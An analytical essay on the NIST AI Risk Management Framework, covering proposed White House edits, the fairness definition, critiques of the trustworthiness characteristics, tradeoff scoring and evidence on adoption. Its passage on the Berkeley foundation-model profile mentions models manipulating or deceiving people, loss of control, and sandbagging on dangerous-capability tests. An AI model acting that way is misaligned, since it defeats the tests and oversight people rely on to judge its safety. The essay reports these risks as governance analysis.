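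| Climate change | MEASURE 2.12, on environmental impact and sustainability; a remark on the energy demands of computing | The environmental impacts risk, with actions to estimate energy and water use (MS-2.12-003) and to check carbon offsets (MS-2.12-004) |

A literal reading of the instruction would change little in version 1.0. *Trump's Plan for AI*, from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, points out that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation or disinformation. The clearest match is GOVERN 3, under which organisations prioritise "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility processes". Even the Profile's description of environmental impacts mentions energy and carbon emissions but not "climate change". Removing the subjects as well as the words would take out MEASURE 2.12 and at least two of the Profile's twelve risks.

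The White House put the instruction under a heading about free speech and American values. It argued that government policy must not interfere with free expression in AI, and that the systems the government buys should reflect "truth rather than social engineering agendas". This concern has some basis in the Profile, where one action (MG-3.2-005) suggests filters to stop a system from generating "inappropriate, harmful, false, illegal, or violent content". Much false or inappropriate speech is legal in the United States, and a company that followed the suggestion strictly could block satire or an unpopular opinion. The Profile is voluntary, but government guidance can influence what companies allow.

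The argument is weaker for deliberate deception. NIST's example is a synthetic image of an explosion at the Pentagon that briefly caused the stock market to fall. The White House also treats fabricated media as a danger in some settings, as CSET reported that the same plan includes measures to help the courts deal with it. NIST could drop the word "misinformation" and still cover fraud, impersonation and factual error. The White House gave no separate reason for removing climate change, and a concern for free speech does not explain why an organisation should stop estimating its models' electricity use.

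The law firm Arnold & Porter wrote in its *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) that companies that have relied on the framework may have to supplement it if they still want to protect against the risks that NIST removes. A large company could probably write the missing guidance itself, but this would be harder for a small one that adopted the framework because it had no experts of its own.

In version 1.0, two and a half years before the plan, NIST defended the passages on diversity by arguing that diverse teams share their assumptions about a technology more openly, which helps them notice problems and emerging risks. In the Profile, NIST added that the quality of red-teaming is related to the testers' background and expertise. Both claims are about finding faults and could be tested. They concern professions and experience as well as demographic groups, so NIST could keep part of the advice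 under either reading of the instruction.

### Whether the fairness characteristic could survive

The White House did not tell NIST to remove fairness or bias. NIST could delete GOVERN 3, which concerns who does the work, without changing MEASURE 2.11, which concerns how fairly a system treats people. When Congress ordered the framework in 2020, it included fairness and bias among the aspects of trustworthiness to define. Laws against discrimination would still apply to lenders and employers whatever NIST wrote.

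The White House also needs some measure of bias. The plan recommends that the government contract only with developers of large language models whose systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". An agency could not check this without defining bias and testing for it. NIST's 2019 list had objectivity where fairness is now, and a revised heading could return to something similar.

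NIST's definition of fairness is more vulnerable than the heading. Removing "equity" from it would raise the question of which differences between groups still count as harmful. A footnote in the Profile partly answers this. NIST acknowledges that people disagree about when a disparity is a harm because they compare it with different baselines, so it highlights cases in which someone is worse off than they would have been without any AI system.

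A hospital might replace human note-takers, who make mistakes in 8% of notes, with an AI tool that makes mistakes in 5% of notes for most patients but in 12% for patients who speak a regional dialect. The dialect speakers are worse off than before, so the tool harms them by NIST's test, whatever one thinks about equity. If the developer reduces the error rate for dialect speakers to 7%, every group is better off than with the human note-takers. The remaining gap of two percentage points would trouble someone who cares about equality between groups, but it would not be a harm by this test.

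A fairness characteristic based on that comparison could probably remain after the edit. It would be narrower, and it would handle systemic bias poorly, which Schwartz and colleagues traced to institutions. If the human note-takers had also served dialect speakers badly, the tool could repeat their mistakes and still pass.

### The revision so far

In a notice on its resource site in August 2026, NIST said it was revising version 1.0 and repeated the White House's instruction, but did not explain how it would carry out that instruction. Neither that notice nor the framework's main page in June included a draft or a publication date.

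The version number should roughly indicate how extensive the changes are. Under the rules in version 1.0, NIST would number a minor revision 1.1 and change the first digit only for a major one. NIST also promised a table listing every change with a date and description, which would make this revision easier to follow than the earlier changes to the list of characteristics. Any edit to the Profile could have legal effects in Texas, where a company's defence can depend on the latest version, as DLA Piper explained.

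On 7 April 2026, NIST released a concept note for another profile of the framework, on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. NIST intends the profile to guide operators towards specific ways of managing risk when they use AI.

The lawyer Jennifer Dickey explained in *AI by any other name?* that on 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official documents other than statutes, but did not require them to rewrite existing documents. By the next day, NIST's topic page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), had a new title, but it still listed the "AI Risk Management Framework" and the concept note under their old names.

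## Objections to the list and evidence on its use

The White House objected to particular subjects in the framework. Researchers have raised broader objections, which would still apply if NIST removed those subjects. These objections concern the word "trustworthy", how the seven characteristics fit together, what the list omits, and whether organisations can act on it.

### Whether "trustworthy" suggests a one-time certificate

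Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone argue in *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) that the word "trustworthy" misleads people who govern AI. In everyday use, it describes a person whose stable character justifies relying on them. They argue that an AI system has no such character, and that its consistent behaviour may show only that conditions have stayed close to those of its training. People still apply the word's everyday assumptions to AI, which affects the safeguards they think of. Lasser-Chere and colleagues conclude that the framework points organisations towards certifying a system once, when they should keep verifying that its outputs stay within acceptable limits.

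Most of the framework's text contradicts the criticism that it treats trustworthiness as something to certify once. It calls for organisations to monitor how the system behaves in production (MEASURE 2.4), evaluate safety risks regularly (MEASURE 2.6) and carry out monitoring plans after deployment that cover user feedback, appeals and incidents (MANAGE 4.1). NIST also describes trustworthiness as a spectrum, which a pass-or-fail certificate could not capture. The strongest support for the criticism is MEASURE 2.5, under which the organisation demonstrates that a system "to be deployed" is valid and reliable. A company that did only this would be certifying its system once, but it would also be ignoring the neighbouring subcategories.

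Some readers may remember the seven headings and never read the subcategories. This is a claim about how people respond to a word, and Lasser-Chere and colleagues offer a conceptual analysis, not an experiment. Researchers could test it by giving two groups of managers the same guidance, except that one version says "trustworthy" and the other says "performing within documented limits", and comparing how much monitoring each group plans.

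Lasser-Chere and colleagues' second objection is to NIST's statement that interpretability can answer "why" the system made a decision. They read this as asking the system to explain its own reasoning. Such an explanation would be weak evidence, because the same statistical process produces both the explanation and the output. But NIST does not specify who answers the question. An analyst could explain a refused loan from the lending model's rules, and MEASURE 2.9 gives that task to the organisation.

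The charge applies better to the 2021 report by Phillips and colleagues, to which NIST refers readers in the same passage. In that report, the system itself supplies the reasons, although they are required to be accurate. A company that asked a chatbot to justify its answers and then filed the replies as an audit would still make the mistake that Lasser-Chere and colleagues describe.

### Mixed categories and overlapping items

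The items on NIST's list differ in kind and overlap, which makes the list harder to test against. Engineers can measure a model's accuracy on a test set, but accountability depends on who in a company answers for mistakes, and fairness depends partly on what a society considers just. Resilience overlaps with robustness, and safety overlaps with both reliability and robustness, since NIST expects safety metrics to reflect them.

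In April 2022, NIST was still sorting the characteristics into three classes. That month, Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote in *Response to NIST AI RMF Initial Draft* that all three classes were really socio-technical and might not be helpful. They also found it unclear how resilience differed from robustness.

NIST did not say whose comments it followed, but version 1.0 matches several of them. It has no classes, although the overlap remains. It calls for human judgement in choosing metrics and thresholds for every characteristic, as Barrett and colleagues had recommended. They had also proposed changing "use" to "use (or abuse/misuse)" in the passage on resilience, and version 1.0 uses almost exactly that wording.

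Overlap between the characteristics causes trouble when someone averages the scores. Suppose a delivery robot scores 0.9 on all seven characteristics until its camera starts failing in heavy rain. The robot is now less robust, less safe and less resilient, so three of its scores fall to 0.6 and its average falls to 0.77. A leak of customers' addresses might lower only the privacy score to 0.6, leaving the average at 0.86. The camera fault looks worse mainly because it is counted three times.

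The best reply is that NIST wrote the list to prompt questions, not to produce a total. Asking about the camera twice takes little extra work, and it may help if a safety engineer and a security engineer look for different consequences. Mixing categories also has a benefit. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 43 papers from two leading conferences on AI ethics and found that researchers often stressed technical precision at the expense of social and ethical questions. A list of only model properties could reinforce that habit. This reply justifies using the list to decide what to investigate, but it does not justify averaging the results.

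### No rule for tradeoffs

An organisation that has to balance seven characteristics needs some way to compare systems that are good at different things. NIST does not supply one, and two of its statements suggest different rules. If trustworthiness is only as strong as its weakest characteristics, the organisation should compare the lowest scores. If some characteristics matter more than others in a given setting, it should weight them. The choice can decide which system wins, as in this hypothetical example:

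| | Validity | Safety | Privacy | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.5 |
| System B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.7 |

System A has the higher average, and System B has the higher minimum. If the average is weighted and *w* is the weight on privacy, System A scores 0.9 − 0.4*w*, which exceeds System B's 0.7 whenever *w* is below 0.5. A further problem with the minimum is that it treats 0.7 for privacy as equal to 0.7 for safety, although the two have no natural common scale.

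NIST's defenders can reply that the right trade-off depends on context. A universal rule would fix how much accuracy to give up for privacy, but that amount should differ between a clinic that treats HIV and a service that recommends songs. The two statements are also compatible if each organisation first sets a minimum for every characteristic that matters in its setting, then weighs the systems that meet every minimum. The clinic might require 0.6 for privacy, which would rule out System A. The music service might require only 0.4 and choose System A. NIST's text allows this procedure but does not describe it.

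Even after an organisation accepts that context decides, it may not know its own weights precisely. Steinle (2025), in *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores*, proposed a method for this situation, called preference sampling:

1. Score each candidate model on each characteristic.
2. Draw a random set of weights that add up to 1. The user can make the draws favour some characteristics, and can make them vary less if confident about the weights.
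3. Multiply each model's scores by the weights, add up the results and record which model has the highest total.
4. Repeat this thousands of times. A model's trustworthiness score is the share of draws that it wins.

Steinle draws the weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which has one parameter for each characteristic. When all three parameters are 1, every set of weights is equally likely. System A then wins 75% of the draws, and System B wins the 25% in which privacy receives more than half of the weight. Raising the parameter for privacy to 3 and leaving the other two at 1 reduces System A's share to about 31% and increases System B's to about 69%.

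Steinle tried the method on published results from two sets of tests for language models, DecodingTrust and TrustLLM. When the weights favoured robustness, GPT-4 came first in 81.2% of the draws on DecodingTrust and 94.0% on TrustLLM. When they favoured privacy, Llama 2 came first in 91.5% and 87.7%. With no preference among the characteristics, Llama 2 came first most often on DecodingTrust (56.3%) and GPT-4 did on TrustLLM (44.8%). These models date from 2023, but rankings of newer ones would also depend on the weights.

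One alternative to using weights is to discard only the models that another model beats on every characteristic. On DecodingTrust, this removed only one of the eight models, which would not help a buyer much.

Preference sampling also has weaknesses. As in Stanton and Jensen's sum, strengths can make up for a very low score, although NIST says trustworthiness is only as strong as its weakest characteristics. The score only compares models with each other, so the best of several bad models could win every draw. Steinle acknowledged that a model that often comes a close second gets no credit for it. The method is most useful for showing an organisation how much its choice depends on its values. The organisation has little to debate if one model wins under almost any plausible weights, but if small changes to the weights reverse the result, it has to decide what it cares about and, as NIST asks,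 justify the decision.

### What the list leaves out

NIST's list has no heading for people's ability to control AI, which a list of what makes AI trustworthy should presumably cover. The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI put "human agency and oversight" first among its seven requirements in 2019. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (Kennedy-Mayo and Gord, 2024) compared these two lists with a third, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and found nine shared ideas, including accountability and transparency but not human oversight. The table below draws on that comparison and also shows where NIST's framework covers the subjects missing from its list.

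| EU expert group's requirement | Closest NIST characteristics | Coverage elsewhere in the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | None | Oversight roles (GOVERN 3.2) and processes (MAP 3.5) |
| Technical robustness and safety | Valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient | |
| Privacy and data governance | Privacy-enhanced | |
| Transparency | Accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable | |
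| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fair, with harmful bias managed | |
| Societal and environmental well-being | None | Effects on society (MAP 5.1) and the environment (MEASURE 2.12) |
| Accountability | Accountable and transparent | |

Barrett and colleagues had pointed out both gaps in their 2022 comments and asked NIST to explain its selection, but NIST's section on the characteristics does not explain it. NIST may have left out oversight because it describes arrangements around a system rather than the system itself, but the same is true of accountability, which NIST included.

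Most of the reply is in the third column, since an organisation that works through all four functions will deal with oversight, though one that copies only the seven headings into its policies will not. Some of the framework's coverage of oversight could also be lost. If NIST followed the White House's instruction by deleting all of GOVERN 3, the part on workforce diversity, it would also remove the oversight provision in GOVERN 3.2, which has little to do with diversity.

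Agency is also broader than oversight. Suppose a mobile game accurately predicts when each player is about to quit and offers a reward at that moment. The company could protect the data, publish how the feature works, treat all players alike and have staff supervise it, and players would still spend more time on the game than they meant to. NIST mentions autonomy in its definition of privacy, but an organisation that mainly checked its data handling could easily miss this harm.

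The Berkeley researchers later extended the framework for developers of the largest general-purpose models. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) keeps NIST's characteristics under the Measure function and adds, under Map, factors that could lead to severe or catastrophic harm. These include failures across many applications at once, misuse for weapons or cyberattacks, manipulation or deception of people, and loss of control over a system. They also include "sandbagging", in which a model performs below its real ability on tests for dangerous capabilities. This would undermine the measurements that the rest of the framework depends on.

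Barrett and colleagues made some of NIST's optional advice a minimum for anyone who uses their profile. Developers must set risk thresholds, look for foreseeable misuse, test models by attacking them and reconsider at each major stage whether to go ahead. Developers who plan to let people download a model should release it in stages first, because they cannot switch off copies that others are running. The profile is also voluntary, and it does not provide everything that a hospital or a bank would need. It shows that others can fill gaps in the framework without changing NIST's list. But Barrett and colleagues put manipulation and loss of control in a separate group of harms, which suggests that these did not fit naturally under the list's seven headings.

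### Turning the framework into decisions

An organisation can hold meetings, fill in documents and build dashboards under the framework without changing any decision about its AI. Simons and Broniatowski (2026), in *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, studied this problem with a simulated lending company. They gave the framework to a language model, GPT-5.5, and had it play one of four roles: a senior executive, the executive in charge of a business line, a middle manager or the owner of the AI system. The system was either a model that scores loan risk or a language-model assistant that helps staff assess applications.

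Each response also concerned one of three problems: the company had refused a borderline applicant with a weak justification, its lending appeared to disadvantage a protected group, or staff had drifted from the intended procedure and come to rely too heavily on the system. There were five responses to each of the 24 combinations, or 120 in total. A language model then scored each response separately against fixed criteria.

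All 120 responses translated the framework into work that suited the role. Fewer had what Simons and Broniatowski call governance value, meaning that the work made the company better able to notice problems, make decisions or correct mistakes. Governance value appeared in all 30 responses from the senior executive, 18 of 30 from the line executive, 6 of 30 from the middle manager and 3 of 30 from the system owner. Simons and Broniatowski attribute the difference to authority rather than better reasoning. System owners may notice a problem first, but they often cannot pause the system or pay for a correction.

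The type of system made little difference to governance value but a large one to risk reduction, for which a response had to show how an action would make harm less likely or less severe:

| | Risk-scoring model | Language-model assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Framework fully fitted the system | 60 of 60 | 33 of 60 |
| Governance value | 27 of 60 | 30 of 60 |
| Plausible risk reduction | 17 of 60 | 5 of 60 |

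Simons and Broniatowski explain the difference by looking at the system-in-use, meaning the AI tool and the workflow, people and supervision around it. The company can check and adjust the scoring model's scores and cut-offs. The assistant may influence which facts a loan officer notices and how they justify a decision, so the company could test the tool thoroughly and still miss the risk. When staff had come to rely too heavily on the assistant, none of the 20 responses plausibly reduced the risk.

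These figures do not estimate how often real companies succeed. Simons and Broniatowski did not intend to predict real behaviour, and they listed the use of simulation, the single industry and the unvalidated scoring as limitations. The perfect results for local work mainly show that a language model can read the framework and write in character. The study's very small p-values show only that the pattern is stable for this model and these prompts, because 120 responses from one model are not comparable to 120 companies.

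The criteria also helped produce the differences between roles. A response could score well overall only if it connected the work to someone with the power to act, which is easier for an executive by definition. The comparison between the two systems is more informative because the scoring did not favour one of them so directly. But the scorer was also a language model and may share the first model's assumptions about lending companies, which human raters could check.

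Simons and Broniatowski argue that their test was, if anything, an easy one, because the simulated staff knew exactly who was responsible for what. This is partly convincing, but a real system owner can phone a colleague in the legal department or keep raising a problem until somebody acts, and a single written response captures neither. The study is best used to decide what to look for in real organisations.

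The framework does address authority. GOVERN 2.3 makes executives responsible for decisions about AI risk, and MANAGE 2.4 makes someone responsible for switching off a system that is not working as intended. Most of the simulated system owners lacked that power, and NIST can only recommend that organisations grant it. Simons and Broniatowski suggest that the guidance could help more by linking each activity to the decision it should improve and the person with authority to make it.

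### Evidence from real organisations

Surveys indicate that many organisations refer to the framework, but the surveys provide little evidence about its effects. IANS Research's *AI Governance is Advancing While the Attack Surface Expands* (2026) reports that 61% of organisations are "aligning to" it, which could mean anything from completing a spreadsheet to cancelling a product. Risk & Insurance's *AI Training Surges Across Organizations, but Governance Frameworks Lag Behind* (2026) reports that 43% of the more than 1,200 businesses surveyed worldwide by the insurance broker Gallagher had no formal framework for managing AI risk.

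The Gallagher figure implies that at most 57% of organisations have a formal framework of any kind, but IANS Research found 61% aligning to NIST's framework. The two surveys may have covered different kinds of organisation, or aligning to a framework may require less than formally adopting it. Both figures measure activity and do not show whether anyone's AI became safer or fairer.

In version 1.0, NIST left evaluating the framework's effectiveness to future work, including how to measure actual improvements in trustworthiness. It encouraged organisations to check whether the framework had helped them. One benefit it expected was an explicit process for deciding whether to deploy a system, and researchers could study this directly. For example, they could follow similar lenders with and without the framework, count how often an assessment delayed, changed or stopped a deployment, and compare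 wrongful refusals and complaints from applicants over the following years.
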